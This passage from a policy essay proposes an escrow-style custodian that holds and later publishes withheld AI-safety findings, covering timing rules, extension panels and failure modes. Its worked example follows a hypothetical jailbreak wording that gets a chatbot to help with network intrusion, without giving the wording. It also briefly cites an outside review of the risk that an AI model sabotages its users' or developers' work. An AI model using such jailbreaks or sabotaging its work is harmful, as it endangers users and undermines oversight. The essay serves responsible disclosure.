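Within a few days, the holder would deposit the complete paper with a custodian, an outside body that can publish it without the holder's cooperation. Software customers already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an agent keeps a supplier's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. The custodian would keep the paper encrypted and divide the key among three trustees, any two of whom could open the file, so that one dishonest trustee could neither leak the paper nor block its release.

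To prove the date, the custodian could publish a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even a comma in the paper changes the fingerprint. The custodian should first add some random text to the file, because otherwise anyone who guessed the paper's contents could calculate the fingerprint and check for a match.

The timing rule would depend on the type of finding:

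| Finding | Timing rule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that one owner can repair | Fixed date, 30 to 90 days away | The custodian publishes |
| Flaw that several owners must repair | Release when all have repaired it, with a latest date | The custodian publishes on the latest date |
| Scientific result from a new model | Release when public models can repeat it, with a latest date | The custodian publishes on the latest date |
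| General insight into training | Sunset clause after six months | The custodian publishes |
| Method that makes a dangerous model much cheaper | Review every six months | A second reviewer decides |
| Biological finding with no countermeasure | Review every year | A second reviewer decides |

Holders would be tempted to classify a general insight as a method for making dangerous models cheaper, because findings in that row have no default release. The custodian should therefore confirm that the holder chose the right row.

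Each paper would come out in parts, each with its own release date. A warning to users about which products are affected can come early, the explanation later, and working code later still or never. To check whether a part gives away the rest, the holder can ask a few outside specialists, and a strong AI model running on the holder's own machines, to reconstruct the missing parts from it before release.

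If somebody else publishes the finding, the holder should publish the matching layers within days. Under this rule, the Brown students' replica would have ended OpenAI's delay in August 2019. But the holder should not have to publish everything, because a rival's paper may describe a weaker version of the finding. The custodian is better placed than the holder to judge how much the two papers overlap because the custodian has both.

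Anyone who wants to extend the secrecy period would apply at least 30 days before the release date to a panel of three people chosen by the custodian and not employed by the holder. The application would have to name an event that would make release safe, or explain why there is none. An extension could last no more than half the original period, and a second request would go to new panel members, as appeals do in Navaie's proposal. The custodian would also appoint someone to argue for release, because the people harmed by secrecy don't know the finding exists and so can't oppose the request themselves.

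The review workload seems manageable. Wasil and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, at the rate laboratories were then publishing, a laboratory's own review board would have to examine only three to ten major decisions in full. Software flaws now number in the thousands, but a fixed release date requires a panel only if the holder wants more time.

Outside reviewers have checked some of what Anthropic withholds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, received an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, and commented on what the public version left out. For another Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version. Readers therefore know how much is missing and that someone outside the company has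 read it. A custodian of withheld findings could similarly publish, every three months, how many it holds, how many are more than a year old, and how many extensions the panels have granted and refused.

The deposit agreement must also cover bankruptcy, because a bankrupt company's secrets are assets that its creditors may want to sell to the highest bidder. A buyer would be bound by the same release dates, and without a buyer the custodian would publish on schedule. Biological findings would pass to a government laboratory that already protects such material. The same clause should apply when an organisation abandons a line of research, as MIRI did.

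### One finding, month by month

Suppose that on January 11, 2027 a company discovers a way of wording requests that defeats its chatbot's safeguards. With this wording, the chatbot helps with 70 of 100 requests to break into computer networks, all of which it should refuse. The wording works almost as well on the models of two competitors, one large and one small.

In January, the company states in writing that it is withholding the paper because anyone who can type could use the wording, and that release will be safe when all three companies have repaired their models. It also declares that it plans to launch a new product in June and that publication before then would be embarrassing. It deposits the paper with the custodian, warns both competitors and a government testing centre, and accepts April 11, 90 days after the discovery, as the latest release date. The custodian's public count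 of withheld flaws rises from 14 to 15.

In February, the company retrains its model, and the wording now works on only 4 of 100 requests. The large competitor gets a similar result, but the small one says it needs until May. Meanwhile the custodian pays ten testers who know nothing about the wording to spend a day trying to defeat the old version of the chatbot, and none of them finds the wording.

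On March 10 the company asks for six more months, until October 11. It argues that the small competitor's model is still vulnerable and that the wording also works on open-weight models, which nobody can repair once people have downloaded them. The person arguing for release replies that the small competitor's customers are relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. She adds that one of the ten testers has now found a weaker version of the wording, and that the June launch is a likelier reason for the length of the request than the repair.

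The panel rejects the argument about open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can already remove the safeguards by other simple techniques, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed, and this will still be true in October. The panel accepts the argument about the small competitor, because others can observe when that repair is finished. It grants a 45-day delay, until May 26, or less if the repair is finished sooner. It also orders the company to publish a warning on April 11 that names the three products and advises customers to add their own filters. The company objects that a warning will send people looking for the wording. The panel accepts that risk because customers can act on the warning without knowing the wording.

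**April.** The warning comes out on April 11, and hobbyists start searching. Two of the ten testers succeed this month.

On May 8 a student posts a version that works on 40 of 100 requests. The custodian compares it with the deposited paper and finds that it exploits the same weakness. The company publishes its explanation and repair within three days but keeps the stronger wording secret. The small competitor finishes its repair on May 19, and the custodian publishes the complete paper the next day.

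In June, the count falls back to 14. The custodian records that the slowest repair took 128 days when 90 were allowed, which will help the next panel judge a similar request.

The finding stayed at least partly secret for 129 days, compared with 273 under the company's request. The small competitor's customers learned of their exposure 38 days before the repair was ready. But the warning probably helped the student too, and for 11 days people could use the student's version on an unrepaired model. Whether the panel was right to order the warning depends on how many customers added filters, which the company could learn by asking the competitor.

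The schedule worked because there was a repair to wait for. A method for making a virus more dangerous would have had no repair to wait for, as with the bird flu papers, so under the rule such findings are reviewed every year and are not released by default.

### How the rule could fail

Panels may grant extensions out of habit, as agencies appear to do when they renew patent secrecy orders each year. Suppose each extension adds three months, holders always ask for another, and panels grant 90 percent of requests. The average finding would get nine extensions, or more than two extra years of secrecy. If panels granted half, the average would be one extension. Supporters of the rule can reply that the published figures would show when a panel approves nine requests in ten, and that holders who must name an event will find it awkward to name a different one each time. Both replies assume that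 somebody reads the figures. A firmer safeguard would be a limit of two extensions for any finding that the custodian publishes by default. After that, only a court or a government agency could extend the secrecy.

The register could reveal what it is meant to protect. If a company's count of withheld cryptographic results rises by one a week after its best cryptographer cancels a conference talk, a rival can guess that the two are connected. Navaie's log is riskier than a count because it would list each restriction with its review date, from which a rival could estimate when the holder expects a repair. Supporters can reply that secrecy about the total lets unjustified secrets accumulate, and that the custodian could pool several companies' figures and publish them three months late. Pooling makes it harder to hold any one company responsible, so the custodian would have to report each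 company's own figures to somebody, probably a regulator.

The custodian would be an attractive target because it would hold several companies' most dangerous findings in one place. Wasil and colleagues think laboratories could store findings in a repository with only marginal risks of leaks or espionage, which looks optimistic given how often governments lose secrets. Dividing the key helps against theft of the files. For its few worst findings, a company could also deposit only a fingerprint and keep the paper, but the custodian could not then publish them without the company's cooperation.

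Two findings that are harmless apart may be dangerous together, and a default release date can make both public in the same week. A custodian with 30 findings would have 435 pairs to compare, and one with 300 would have 44,850. Reviewers could check 435 pairs, but with 44,850 they would have to compare only findings on the same subject. An AI model could compare more, if the custodian ran it on machines with no outside connection. Supporters can fairly say that nobody makes such comparisons across companies today, because no company sees another's secrets. The custodian should also avoid a common release day, such as the December 31 on which American records are automatically declassified, and spread related findings over several months.

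A public date can also encourage attacks. An attacker who already has the finding has a reason to use it before the date, because it will be worth much less afterward. Attackers who don't have it can prepare to strike on the day of publication, before slower users have protected themselves. The custodian allows individual dates to stay private, because someone other than the holder knows the date and can enforce it. Attackers may still infer from a warning or a sudden round of repairs that time is short. Supporters can answer that defenders respond to deadlines too, as Project Zero's figures suggest, and that attackers with a secret method would use it at some point anyway.

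The most serious weakness is that no one can make a company join. A company that deposits its easy findings and hides the difficult ones would look responsible. Recent negotiations over outside safety testing suggest that companies can retreat from voluntary promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider valuable property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

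Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. That request is reasonable, and software vendors get the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, sets out terms for four outside groups, including disclosure periods and a procedure for disputes. Transluce, one of the groups, described the conditions on its own work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which covers a pilot of only six weeks. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Even so, the companies did let outsiders in, and critics can object to specific terms because they are published.

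Navaie explains the reluctance as a coordination problem. If only one laboratory accepts reviews and paperwork, it bears the expense while its competitors move faster. Navaie suggests that conferences could require the procedures for papers on safety, that funders could pay for independent checks, and that regulators and government buyers could favour companies that comply. Conferences have little power over a company that doesn't want to publish, but a government could refuse to buy from any AI company without a deposit agreement. The agreement could include financial penalties for findings that the company failed to declare. Undeclared findings would come to light mostly through employees, so the agreement would also have to protect staff who report them to the custodian.

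Governments can also undermine the rule. If the NSA asked a company to keep a finding secret, the company would probably agree. A custodian in the United States might have to obey a lawful order not to publish. It could still report how many findings it was holding at a government's request, unless the order prohibited that too.

Navaie accepts that rich companies could produce convincing paperwork without substance, and proposes two safeguards. Independent teams would check a random sample of the major safety claims, and anyone could report errors through a public channel. Both safeguards make it riskier to fake evidence for a claim, but they do little about findings that a company never deposited. A respected register would also make outsiders less likely to look for missing findings.
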